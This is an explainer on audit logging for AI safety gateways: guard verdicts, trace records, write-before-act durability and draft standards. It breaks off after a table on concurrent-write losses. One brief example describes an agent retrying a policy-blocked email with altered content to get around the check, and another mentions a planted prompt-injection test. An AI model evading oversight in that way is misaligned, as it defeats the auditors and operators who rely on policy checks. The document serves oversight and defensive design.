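# Audit logs for AI safety gateways: append-only records, unfinished traces and the reconstruction of guard decisions

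## What a model gateway does and why it keeps an audit log

A model gateway is a service that sits between applications and a large language model. Every request and answer passes through the gateway, which can inspect, alter or stop any of them. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes one commercial gateway as a proxy between an application and model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) includes routing, usage limits, logging and caching in its working definition of a gateway. Operators also install safety checks at the gateway because they then cover every application behind it, whichever model they use.

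For the same reason, the gateway is a convenient place to keep an audit log, a record that someone other than the operator's engineers can later use to establish what happened to a request. The log is append-only, meaning that the gateway may add records but nobody may change or remove existing ones.

### Five stages and one request

For example, an energy company might run a gateway between its help chat application and the model. At 10:04:07 one morning, a customer types, "Why is my March bill higher than February's? My account number is 4471-902." The chat application sends the message to the gateway, which handles it in five stages.

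1. **Accept.** The gateway confirms that the chat application may use the model and gives the request an identifier, 7f3a.
2. **Input guard.** A check examines the message for attempts to override the model's instructions. It finds none and returns "allow".
3. **Model call.** The gateway forwards the message, and the model returns a draft answer about a change of tariff.
4. **Output guard.** Another check examines the draft for unsafe content and for other customers' personal data, and it too returns "allow".
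5. **Release.** The gateway sends the answer to the chat application at 10:04:12, and the customer reads it.

Working gateways follow this order more or less closely. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that runs in strict sequence in front of a model that analyses security alerts. If the input check blocks a message, the main model never receives it. A message that passes requires three model calls in a row (input check, answer, output check), while an unguarded request requires one. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, shortens the wait by running some input checks during the model call and cancelling the call if a check fails. Its gateway also skips output guards when an application asks for a streamed answer, because the text reaches the client in pieces before there is a complete answer to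 examine.

The energy company's gateway takes neither shortcut. Each stage ends before the next begins, and the output guard receives the whole draft before the customer sees any of it.

### Guards, verdicts and enforced actions

A guard is a check in the gateway that judges an input, an output or a proposed action, such as a model's request to run a command on another system. The simplest guard is a fixed rule, such as a pattern that matches card numbers. A guard can also be a classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, gives Llama Guard as an example. The operator can also have a second general-purpose language model judge the content against a policy written in plain words. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* documents a guard of this kind. The evaluating model must return a "flagged"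 field, true or false, and may add a confidence between 0 and 1. The gateway blocks whenever "flagged" is true, however low the confidence.

Koutidis and colleagues compared several arrangements on 200 attack messages and 1,000 harmless log lines. A rule-based filter caught all 50 of the attacks that used look-alike letters, Base64 encoding, invisible characters or fake system labels. It raised no false alarms and needed no model calls, but it was built to reverse exactly those disguises and cannot recognise an attack that uses none of them. A gateway whose guards were full language-model calls caught 94.5% of all the attacks and wrongly blocked one harmless line, with a median response time of 14.14 seconds. When a small language model first sorted the messages and passed on only the suspicious ones, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the gateway caught only 58.0% of the attacks. These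 times come from a single desktop-class machine and would differ elsewhere. The trade-off explains why operators combine several guards on one request, which leaves several judgements to record.

A guard's *verdict* is its conclusion: allow, block, or escalate to a person. The *enforced action* is what the gateway then does. These are separate facts, and separate components often produce them. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for systems of several cooperating agents, the guards issue verdicts and a separate enforcement mechanism acts on them.

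The operator's settings can also make the gateway's action differ from the guard's verdict. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" for trying out a guard without disturbing users. In the sample output, the guard has detected violent content ("detected": true) and the gateway has taken no action ("action": "NONE"). Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025) describes a similar choice between flagging and blocking, and Google Cloud has an inspect-only mode for its Model Armor filters. A gateway can also block a request that one of its guards allowed, because Databricks, for example, runs up to three blocking guards in parallel and stops the request as soon as any of them rejects it.

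### Audit log and debugging telemetry

Most gateways already produce telemetry, the measurements and event records that engineers use to monitor and repair a system. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), monitoring platforms for language-model applications collect traces, token counts, response times, evaluation results and sometimes inputs and outputs for performance monitoring, debugging and quality assurance. An audit log may hold much of the same information, but it differs in who reads it, why they read it, how long the operator keeps it and how much of it the operator can tolerate losing.

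Telemetry is normally read by developers who work on the system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) contrasts them with the auditors, regulators and incident responders who read audit records, and who may arrive long after the event and have access to only part of the evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) explains the contrast in terms of trust. Monitoring tools are meant to help a cooperative operator find faults, on the assumption that the same party produces and uses the data. That assumption fails in a dispute, where the operator may have a motive to rewrite the history.

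The purpose of a record depends on who reads it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) observes that conventional operating-system telemetry covers which resources a program used, whereas records of an agent's behaviour must also cover why it took an action and whether policy allowed it. For request 7f3a, telemetry might show that the output guard took 900 milliseconds, which an engineer needs to know when the chat is slow. A customer who complains about the answer needs the guard's verdict on that draft. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for investigating accidents among autonomous agents, notes that ordinary telemetry falls short for this use because it does not tie entries to an identifiable signer or prove that the trace is complete.

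Telemetry and audit logs differ widely in retention and in how much loss they can tolerate. Engineers discard some telemetry on purpose. For applications that generate large volumes of data, Microsoft recommends sampling, or keeping only a portion, because the rest adds cost without improving diagnosis much. If the energy company kept one request in ten, its engineers could still see that the output guard had slowed down, but there would be a 90% chance that the records of request 7f3a were gone.

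*Project Proposal* (mlenkeit, 2024) asked OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting telemetry, to form a working group on audit logs, which the standard did not then cover. The proposal says audit logs differ from regular application logs because operators usually have to keep them for long periods and software providers must guarantee that they are complete. It also warns that OpenTelemetry's collector, the program that receives and forwards the data, may lose records in transit. One reviewer thought "guaranteed delivery" too strong and preferred to speak of a certain level of guarantee, which is probably more accurate, since no storage survives every accident. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud infrastructure, accepts any supported store for telemetry but recommends durable write-once storage for audit logs.

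Tallam expects audit records to flow into the monitoring systems that a company already has, so none of this requires two sets of software. But Tallam rejects the common practice of labelling part of an ordinary log stream "compliance" and treating it as an audit log, when the developers who wrote the code chose what to log and nobody checked that it was complete.

### What an investigator needs to know

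Three similar words need separating at this point. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish them as follows:

- *Accountability* is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations.
- *Auditability* is a property of the system. It produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
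- *Auditing* is the activity of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. A gateway's audit log helps make a system auditable, but auditability alone does not make it accountable, because a company can keep an excellent log that nobody reads.

To illustrate the problem, Nian and colleagues describe a company's software agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information. The auditor then wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. An investigator at a gateway approaches these questions by asking three narrower ones about each guard.

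A guard rarely receives everything the model does. Databricks passes its input guards only the text of the last user message, without earlier turns or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). TrueFoundry's guards examine the whole conversation by default, but not the system prompt. If the energy company's customer had pasted a suspicious instruction two messages earlier, a Databricks input guard could not have found it, and an "allow" would have been correct for the text it received.

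The log needs to record the guard's verdict, with enough detail to identify the guard and the policy in force. An investigator can't rely on rerunning the guard to recover the verdict, because a language model may give a different one on the same text.

Even when the gateway enforces a verdict, the verdict alone is not enough to establish what happened next. In the gateway of Koutidis and colleagues, a block at the input stage means that the main model never received the message. On TrueFoundry's gateway, the model may have been working on the message for some time before the cancellation. This matters if the operator was worried about confidential text reaching an outside provider.

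### Why one status field is not enough

The cheapest way to record a request is to keep one row for it, with a status field that the gateway updates as the work proceeds. Suppose that the output guard had objected to the draft answer in request 7f3a. The gateway would have written to the row twice:

```
10:04:10   request 7f3a   status = "blocked"
10:04:12   request 7f3a   status = "released"
```

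The second write replaces the first, so an investigator who opens the row that afternoon finds only "released" and can't tell what led to it. The model may have produced another draft, which the guard allowed. An employee may have reviewed the blocked draft and released it. The operator may have been running the guard on trial, in which case the customer received the text the guard had flagged. A request that no guard flagged would leave the same row.

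Keeping both lines would at least record that there was an objection. A reader still couldn't answer the three questions, because neither line contains the draft, and "blocked" could mean either the guard's verdict or the gateway's action.

*Auditable Agents* gives an example of the same kind of loss. A log shows that an agent queried customer records and sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent had tried again with altered content, and that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. For such cases, Nian and colleagues add a third finding to "comply" and "violate", which is undecidable from the record.

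Databricks' gateway product, in beta as of May 2026, reuses a status field but keeps the evidence needed to recover a guard's decision. When an output guard blocks an answer, the gateway's table of model traffic keeps the model's raw answer but replaces the status code with 400, the code for a rejected request. The usage table gives the same 400 to requests that an input guard blocked, but a reader can identify these by their token counts, which are zero because the model never ran. The guard's response is in another table under the same request identifier, so an investigator can recover its decision by joining the tables, but not from the status column alone.

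An append-only log avoids the overwriting because the gateway adds a new record for each event without changing earlier ones. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance also calls for recording each event when it happens rather than reconstructing it after the task ends. One request therefore produces several records, and the log needs a way to link them.

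OpenSearch's *OpenTelemetry* explains that a *trace* in telemetry represents a single request as it moves through a system. In an audit log, the trace is all the records that belong to one request, joined by a shared identifier, here 7f3a. The last is the *terminal record*, which states how the request ended. In this case, the gateway released the answer at 10:04:12. A trace without a terminal record is a *partial trace*. Every trace is partial while the gateway is still working on the request, so a missing terminal record does not by itself mean that anything went wrong.

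## What each stage of the pipeline records

An investigator can only put a trace together if every record in it has the same basic fields. Suppose that the draft answer to request 7f3a had contained another customer's address. The output guard blocks the draft, and the gateway sends the customer a refusal instead. When the guard returns its verdict, the gateway adds this record to the log:

```
request     7f3a
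sequence    7
stage       output guard
event       finish
time        2026-04-14T10:04:10.785Z
writer      gateway-2
version     output-guard 3.1, policy 12
payload     p3
outcome     block
```

### The fields of a record

The gateway copies the *request identifier* into every record of the trace. A real gateway needs a longer value than 7f3a, so that no two requests share one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for the logs of AI agents, requires a randomly generated 128-bit identifier for each session. SignalForge, which uses language models to draft tests and descriptions for database tables, keeps four append-only logs, but no identifier covers all the stages of a run. Its *Audit JSONL & sidecar consumer guide* tells readers to match records by table name and time. That works when runs follow one another, but two overlapping runs on the same table would be hard to separate.

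The *sequence number* counts the records within a trace. A reader who finds records 6 and 8 knows that record 7 is missing, but a record missing from the end leaves no gap in the numbers. Sharif's format instead establishes the order by putting the previous record's identifier in each new record.

The *stage* field is one of the five steps in the pipeline, and the *event* field marks whether that step has started or finished. The *time* field is when the event happened, in universal time to the millisecond.

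The *writer* is the process that wrote the record, here one of the company's gateway machines. The gateway writes all the records, including those about guards and the model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the code around a model should write the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Sharif's draft allows agents with weak credentials to keep their own logs but treats these as weaker evidence, because an agent could leave things out. For better-verified agents, it recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway. The gateway also writes the guards' records because a guard that has crashed cannot record its own crash.

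The *component version* identifies the component that did the work, rather than the one that wrote the record. For a guard, it includes both the software version and the policy version. If the company tightens the policy at 10:05, a reader can still see that policy 12 applied to this draft. Fully explaining the verdict requires other fields, such as the guard's score and threshold.

The *payload reference* points to the text that the stage handled, which the gateway stores elsewhere. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and directs operators who need them to use a separate store with its own access controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same separation and can encrypt the stored text. This separation keeps one customer's address out of the energy company's log, which nobody may edit. But record 7 is much less useful if the other store loses p3.

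The *outcome* appears only when a stage finishes. For a guard it is the verdict, and for a model call it is completion or an error. Recording it in a fixed field with a fixed set of values makes the log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt-injection incident in a synthetic log and looked for the relevant guard evaluation. A text search of unstructured logs returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search on a dedicated policy field returned only the correct record. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but text searches generally have this problem because words like "guardrail" turn up in many records unrelated to a verdict.

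Sharif requires an outcome in every record, even one written before the action. In a record written beforehand, "success" means that the system authorised the action, while in one written afterwards it means that the action worked. In the draft's worked example, a record marked as written before a sanctions check has the outcome "success" and a latency of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could know until the check had ended. Leaving the outcome out of start records avoids this.

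A log kept for years also needs a format version in each record, because nobody may convert the old records when the format changes. SignalForge numbers the format of each kind of record separately. It raises the number when a developer removes a field, renames it or changes its meaning, but not when a developer adds an optional field, which older software can ignore.

### The trace of a blocked answer

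The complete trace of the blocked request has nine records. The table leaves out the request identifier (7f3a) and the writer (gateway-2), which are the same in every record.

| No. | Time | Stage | Event | Component version | Payload | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04:07.120 | Accept | received | gateway 5.2 | p1 (customer's message) | |
| 2 | 10:04:07.125 | Input guard | start | input-guard 2.4, policy 12 | p1 | |
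| 3 | 10:04:07.410 | Input guard | finish | input-guard 2.4, policy 12 | p1 | allow |
| 4 | 10:04:07.415 | Model call | start | model A | p2 (full prompt) | |
| 5 | 10:04:09.880 | Model call | finish | model A | p3 (draft answer) | completed |
| 6 | 10:04:09.885 | Output guard | start | output-guard 3.1, policy 12 | p3 | |
| 7 | 10:04:10.785 | Output guard | finish | output-guard 3.1, policy 12 | p3 | block |
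| 8 | 10:04:10.790 | Release | start | gateway 5.2 | p4 (refusal) | |
| 9 | 10:04:10.840 | Release | finish (terminal) | gateway 5.2 | p4 | refusal sent |

The input guard receives payload p1, and the model receives payload p2, which also contains the operator's standing instructions. An investigator can therefore check whether the guard received the text it missed.

The verdict is in record 7 and the enforced action is in records 8 and 9. If the company had been running the output guard on trial, record 7 would be the same, but record 8 would refer to the draft, p3, instead of the refusal.

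The accept stage has a single record, since it takes only a few milliseconds and the other stages can't begin without it. Record 9 closes both the release stage and the whole trace. "Refusal sent" means only that the gateway finished sending the text, so the customer may not have read it.

### What three designs lose in a crash

Instead of writing nine records for one question about a bill, a gateway could write one summary when the request ends, or one record for each decision. These designs differ most when something goes wrong partway through a request. For example, the gateway process might die at 10:04:10.200, while the output guard is still examining the draft.

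| Design | Records in the complete trace | Records left after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per request | 1 | None |
| One record per decision | 2 | Input guard: allow |
| Paired start and finish records | 9 | Records 1 to 6 |

The summary design loses everything, including the fact that the customer's message had already gone to the model provider. An operator might not know that the request existed.

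Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on a group of machines, has a staged audit log that can serve as a comparison. Users and programs control the machines through its API server, which handles their requests much as a gateway does. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four stages at which the server can write an event:

- *RequestReceived*: the request has arrived and the server has not yet passed it on for processing.
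- *ResponseStarted*: the server has sent the response headers but not the body. Only long-running requests have this stage, such as a "watch", which keeps a connection open for updates.
- *ResponseComplete*: the server has finished the response and will send no more bytes.
- *Panic*: an internal failure occurred.

An ordinary request therefore produces only two events, RequestReceived and ResponseComplete. If the machine loses power between them, the first event shows that the request arrived but not how far it got. There will be no Panic event either, because the process must keep running long enough to write one.

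Administrators can also turn stages off. The example policy in the official documentation omits the RequestReceived stage for every request, so an ordinary request produces only a ResponseComplete event. This halves the number of events but leaves one summary per request, with the weakness described above.

Kubernetes records the results of checks as labels that the server attaches to a request's event. Schimanski and Szulik's *Audit in Kubernetes, the Future is Here* lists several, including the authorization decision, the reason for it, and whether a check on software images "failed open" (let the request through because the check itself had failed). The labels have no start or finish of their own, and a crash before the server writes the event would lose them too.

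*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture that writes exactly one log entry per decision. Software agents can't change the system's shared state themselves, so they propose changes to a "meta-agent", which tests each proposal against rules that must always hold. For example, suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each could see only its own plans, they might overspend together, but the meta-agent can see both proposals and decline one. For a refusal, the log entry contains the rule that the change would have broken. For an acceptance, it contains the new state and a proof that the rules still hold.

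This works for Sterling because the meta-agent decides by running through a fixed checklist, and nothing outside the system happens while it does so. It is also the only writer, so its entries form a single chronological sequence. In the gateway example, however, the model call takes almost two and a half seconds and sends the customer's words to another company. With one record per decision, the log after the crash contains only "input guard: allow". The log would be identical whether the gateway crashed before the model call, during it or while the output guard was working.

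Paired start and end records narrow this down. Record 5 shows that the model returned a draft, and record 6 shows that the output guard had started checking it. The lack of a release record indicates that the draft was not released only if the gateway always stores a stage's start record before beginning that stage. A verdict can still be lost if the process dies after the guard reaches it but before it is recorded.

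The extra records add only modest time and storage. Shah and Kathrotia measured how long their own logging code took to record eight kinds of event, with 2,500 trials of each. The median was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of them and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a request that produces nine records adds about 4.7 kilobytes, or 4.7 gigabytes a day for a gateway that handles a million requests daily. The timings cover the logging step and simple checks that need no model call. Running a guard that uses a language model takes far longer than logging its result.

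### Retries, fallbacks, streams and parallel guards

Few gateways always run five stages exactly once and in order. To handle most exceptions, the log needs only one more field, a *step identifier* that appears in both the start and finish records of a step.

When a model call times out and the gateway retries it, the retry gets its own pair of records and its own step identifier. The first pair stays in the log with the outcome "timeout". If the gateway reused the original pair, the log would show one slow call instead of two, and a reader would not know that the provider had received the customer's message twice. Shah and Kathrotia note that an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can carry out an action several times on a single approval, so their record format counts how often the agent has used each approval.

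A retry by the chat application reaches the gateway as a new request with a new identifier. If the application also sends the old identifier, the gateway can store it in the first record of the new trace. Without that link, the retry looks in the log like a second customer's question with the same wording.

A *fallback* is a retry with another model, usually because the first is overloaded or unavailable. The gateway records the failed call to model A and then a new pair of records for model B. It must also run the output guard on B's draft and record that as a separate step, since a verdict on one model's draft doesn't apply to another's. A summary with a single "model" field would probably keep only the last name, so a reader would blame model B for a delay that model A caused.

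When an answer is streamed, the customer starts reading before the model has finished, so the start record for release comes before the finish record for the model call. Sharif handles this with a third value, "concurrent", for a record written during an action, and Kubernetes has its ResponseStarted stage for the same purpose. Neither is enough when a guard checks the stream piece by piece and rejects it partway through. An investigator will want to know how much text had already gone out, so the gateway should record the last piece it released as well as the verdict.

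A gateway that skips the output guard for streamed answers, as TrueFoundry's does, should write a record with the outcome "skipped". If it writes nothing, a reader can't tell whether the guard was skipped deliberately or its record was lost.

Parallel guards are the clearest case for step identifiers. Suppose that one output guard looks for personal data while another looks for unsafe content:

```
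6   output guard   start    step c   personal data
7   output guard   start    step d   unsafe content
8   output guard   finish   step d   allow
9   output guard   finish   step c   block
```

Without the step identifiers, a reader could attribute the block to the wrong guard. If the gateway cancels the remaining guards as soon as one blocks, each cancelled guard needs a finish record with the outcome "cancelled", or it will look as though it crashed.

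Record 8 comes before record 9 in this trace only because the gateway wrote it first. Neither verdict influenced the other, though a reader could easily infer otherwise from the sequence numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by sending all events through one writer, which numbers them, and giving simultaneous events an optional group tag. The tag lets a reader distinguish the order in which the recorder observed events from the order of cause and effect.

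Sharif's draft is less convenient for parallel guards. It requires each session to form a single chain, and an agent that splits into parallel paths must open a new session for each path. The original session needs a record that refers to each new one. If a gateway applied this rule strictly, running three guards in parallel would create three extra sessions for one customer's question, and a reader would have to follow the references to reassemble the full record.

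### Why clocks cannot order the records

Large gateways need sequence numbers because they run on many machines whose clocks never agree exactly, so sorting records by time can put them in the wrong order. Timestamps are enough on a single machine whose clock never moves backwards. Across machines, each clock drifts at its own rate, and synchronising them over a network only keeps the error small. Sharif tells implementers to raise an alert when the drift exceeds 100 milliseconds.

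In the example, the output guard finishes at 10:04:10.785 and the release starts 5 milliseconds later. Suppose a second machine handles the release and its clock is 50 milliseconds behind, well within that limit. The machine would record the release at 10:04:10.740. An investigator who sorts the records by time would then conclude that the gateway began sending the answer before the guard finished, and might report a serious fault that never happened.

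The error can also hide a real fault. If the second clock were fast instead, a release that began before the verdict could appear to follow it. More precise timestamps don't help, because the clock would still be wrong.

A sequence number does not depend on any clock. If one gateway process handles the whole request, it can count the records as it writes them. If the request moves to another process, the first can pass the current count along with it, and the second continues from there. This fails if two processes work on the request at the same time, because they might give two records the same number. A single writer then has to assign the numbers, as in the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues.

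In Sharif's format, each record links to the previous one, and times within a session may never decrease. The time rule can expose a backdated record, but it can also cause false alarms. In the example, the slow clock would make the recorded times go backwards, and a checking program would report a failure although nobody had altered anything.

The numbers within a trace give the order of events in that trace only. If two requests passed through different machines within a few milliseconds of each other, and neither affected the other, it may be impossible to tell from the log which came first. An investigator can usually accept this if the conclusion doesn't depend on the order.

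### What the draft standards specify

Operators would rather adopt a shared format than invent one, because outside auditors could then read the log with tools they already have. No standard has been settled on yet, and the existing proposals differ in how well they accommodate guards.

The basic unit of OpenTelemetry, the telemetry standard, is the *span*. A span describes one operation with a start and an end, and software normally exports it only after the operation has ended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an inference span as a client's call to a model that generates a response or requests the use of a tool. The recommended name combines the type of operation and the requested model, so a fallback to model B would appear as a second span with a different name. The definition covers the model call (records 4 and 5 in the example) but not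 the checks before and after it.

Software vendors have added their own guard spans. Microsoft publishes a Python library with a span for guard evaluations that records the guard's name, what it examined and its decision, such as "allow". The documentation recommends attaching each guard span to the operation that the guard protects. Several guards can share one operation, which suits guards that run in parallel on the same model call. NVIDIA's *span reference* describes spans that an experimental version of its NeMo Guardrails software produces while handling a request.

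OpenTelemetry's conventions will probably change. The project marks both the inference span and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* as being in "Development", and it has moved the conventions to a separate repository. Software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier of the conventions is supposed to keep producing the old format unless the user opts in to the new one, so two gateways can both follow OpenTelemetry's instructions and still give the same field different names.

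Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is closer in purpose to an audit log. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The second version appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including identifiers for the record and session, the agent's version, the action type, the outcome, and a digest of the previous record that helps reveal changes.

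The August version added the field showing whether a record was made before or after the action. Developers who had built on the first version had pointed out that a log could satisfy the format without proving that a policy check came before the action. A refusal must now be recorded before the action would have run. Under the draft, systems that EU law classes as high-risk should produce two records for every action that changes something outside the system, one for the authorization and one for the result. This resembles the paired design, but the first record is written once the decision has been made, not when a guard starts work.

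The draft has no record type for a guard. Its seven types include tool calls, delegation and errors. The closest to a guard's verdict is "decision", which the draft defines as a decision by the agent. A gateway could record a block as a decision with the outcome "denied" and name the policy in an optional field. The nine standard reasons for a denial include missing permissions, revoked identities and sanctions, but not unsafe content or personal data, so the energy company would have to add its own reason code. Verdicts from a guard on trial are even harder to record, because "denied" means that a check stopped the action, and a guard on trial doesn't stop actions.

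The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which Sharif submitted as an individual. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF meeting on the wider subject of auditing agents, but the request was marked "declined" on 6 July 2026. Competing drafts include the IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), which proposes a format for records of agents' conversations.

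Shah and Kathrotia make the most explicit provision for guards. They propose one type of record for every transfer of information within an agent system, such as when the agent reads a web page, saves something to memory or acts on another system. One of the record's six groups of fields lists the checks that the system ran and their results. It also marks whether each check followed a fixed rule or used a model. An auditor may want to treat the two differently, because hostile text can mislead a model.

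Shah and Kathrotia tested the format on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Software that used the full records detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. When it used spans modelled on OpenTelemetry's conventions, it detected 23.3% and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the sound runs. The comparison probably overstates the new format's advantage, because they planted the kinds of fault that its fields are meant to expose. It is still good evidence that a log of model calls alone misses much of what goes wrong around them.

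Shah and Kathrotia's format puts the check results in a single record for each transfer, so if a gateway crashed during a check, the log might not show that the check had begun. An operator who wants both paired records and a proper place for verdicts would have to write a start record before each guard runs, then a finish record containing the check results in Shah and Kathrotia's format.

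## When records are written, and what happens if the log fails

When the output guard blocks the draft answer to request 7f3a, the gateway creates record 7 in its own memory. If the gateway crashed at that moment, the record would be lost. An investigator can use the record only after it reaches storage that would survive a gateway crash, and it usually passes through several places on the way.

### From memory to replicated storage

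The table shows the path of record 7 through a common setup, where a collector such as OpenTelemetry's receives records from several gateways and writes them to files.

| Where record 7 is | What would destroy it there |
|---|---|
| The gateway's memory | A crash of the gateway process |
| A buffer in the gateway, where records wait to be sent together | The same crash, which also destroys everything else in the buffer |
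| The collector's memory | A crash of the collector |
| The operating system's file cache on the collector's machine | A power cut or a crash of the operating system |
| That machine's disk | The loss of the disk |
| Replicated storage, with copies on several machines | The loss of every copy, or a deletion that the storage system repeats on all of them |

When a program writes to a file, the operating system normally copies the data into its own memory, called the file cache, reports success and moves the data to the disk later. The record survives if the collector crashes after that copy, but a power cut before the data reaches the disk would destroy it. To prevent this loss, the collector can make a *sync* call, which returns only when the operating system has put the data on the disk.

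After the sync, the record is durable as long as the disk survives the crash. Many cloud machines have temporary disks that are deleted along with the machine, so a record on one of them is not durable until it has been copied elsewhere.

The collector has to sync each record to durable storage before confirming it to the gateway. If it confirms on receipt, the gateway will treat the record as safe while the record exists only in the collector's memory.

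### Writing before acting

Under the *write-before-act rule*, the gateway must durably store the record of a stage before that stage takes effect. In the example, it must store record 4, the start of the model call, before it sends the customer's message to the model provider, and record 8 before it sends the refusal to the customer.

The rule matters if the gateway crashes between the two steps. If it sends the message first and crashes before writing record 4, the log ends with the input guard's "allow". An investigator would conclude that the message never left the company, although the provider has it, and nothing in the log would prompt anyone to check.

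If the gateway instead writes record 4 first and crashes before sending anything, an investigator reading the log could also be misled, this time into thinking that the provider received a message it never got. But the investigator has a record to follow up and can ask the provider. If the company has to tell customers whose data went outside, it might warn one person unnecessarily, whereas sending before logging could leave somebody unwarned.

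*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for confining AI coding agents, applies this order to the operations that an agent requests. A broker between the agent and the operation adds an authorisation record before an allowed operation runs and a final record with the result afterwards. If the broker can't add the authorisation record, the operation doesn't run. If it can't add the final record, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already happened.

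Changing the order of writes can't remove that second problem, because the gateway can't record how a model call ended until it has ended. A crash can therefore always leave a call without a finish record. The rule only ensures that the start record survives.

A guard's verdict is also a finish record, but the gateway can still protect it because it doesn't act on the verdict until the next stage. Records 7 and 8 go into the same file in order, so one sync makes both durable before the refusal goes out. No step has to wait for record 9, so the whole trace needs only four waits: before the input guard, the model call, the output guard and the release.

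The gateway should also make each payload durable in the separate payload store before it writes the record that refers to it. If record 8 is durable but p4, the refusal it refers to, is not, a crash could leave a trace that shows a release but not what the gateway released.

### How much a buffer can lose

Under the write-before-act rule, logging is *synchronous*, which means the gateway waits until the record is written before it acts. Many systems log *asynchronously*. The gateway puts the record in a buffer and continues, and another part of the program periodically sends the buffer's contents to storage. This is faster, but a crash destroys any records still in the buffer.

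Suppose a large gateway handles 200 requests a second and writes five records for each. If it empties its buffer once a second, a crash can destroy up to 1,000 records. Each request takes several seconds, so those records would come from several hundred traces. Some traces would disappear entirely, and others would lose only their latest records.

If a buffer holds 30,000 records before it empties, a crash could destroy the records of 30 seconds of traffic, or 6,000 requests. At nine records per request, as in the example trace, the same buffer would fill in about 17 seconds, but a crash could still destroy 30,000 records.

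*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway inside an experimental operating system. The gateway checks the calls that AI agents make to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for such calls. It writes its audit log to a 4-megabyte buffer in memory, which holds about 30,000 records. When the buffer is full, the system moves the oldest records to storage at its next checkpoint.

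Son also calculates that the gateway's slowest check, which uses a language model, can handle about 2.8 calls a second. At that rate, with one record per call, the buffer would take almost three hours to fill. A slow gateway with a large buffer can therefore lose records from a much longer period than a fast one, even though it loses no more of them.

The lost records are also the newest, which are often the ones an investigator most wants. If a malformed request crashes the gateway, the records that would identify the request are probably still in the buffer.

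### What it costs to wait

Over 64 harmless calls on a desktop processor, Son measured an average of 0.73 microseconds to add a record to the buffer, including the time to compute a digest that links it to the previous record. Son estimates that writing to permanent storage on every decision, which Governed MCP does not yet do, would take about 1 millisecond, over a thousand times as long. Son calls the effect on throughput significant.

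The effect on this gateway would probably be small. The language-model check takes 358 milliseconds on the default model, so another millisecond would make a call less than 0.3% slower. The extra time matters more for a gateway that has fast rules as guards or handles heavy traffic.

If each sync takes 1 millisecond, a single writer that synced every record separately would be busy all the time at 1,000 records a second. The usual remedy is to sync records in groups. If the writer syncs every 10 milliseconds, each sync covers about ten records and the writer is busy only a tenth of the time. A request waits at most about 11 milliseconds for each sync, so the four waits in the example trace would add at most about 44 milliseconds to a request that takes 3.7 seconds.

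Grouping, like buffering, holds records in memory, but with grouping the gateway doesn't act until the records are on disk. A crash can still destroy a group that is in memory, but the stages it records will not have started.

Published timings for complete gateways are hard to compare because they cover different steps. Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, a gateway that checks agents' tool calls before they run and produces signed, linked records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds at the median, 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. These times include extracting the call's contents, a network round trip, classification and the policy check. The listed steps don't include waiting for a record to reach the disk, so the figures show that checking and recording calls adds little delay, but they don't measure the delay from making records durable.

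*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a similar control layer for agents, times the recording step separately. On a single machine, it took 0.71 milliseconds at the median and 3.18 at the 95th percentile. This is close to Son's estimate for a permanent write, but a recording time means little unless we know whether it covers writing to disk or only to the file cache. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects*, for instance, can sync every record to disk, but its designers switched this off for their measurements. They describe its linked records as a way to detect tampering, not as a guarantee that final outcomes survive a crash.

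### Losing records without a crash

A gateway can also lose records while everything is running normally. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system in which several components add records to one shared file, the ledger. When the test cases ran one at a time, the ledger was complete. When several processes wrote at once, records went missing:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
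|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

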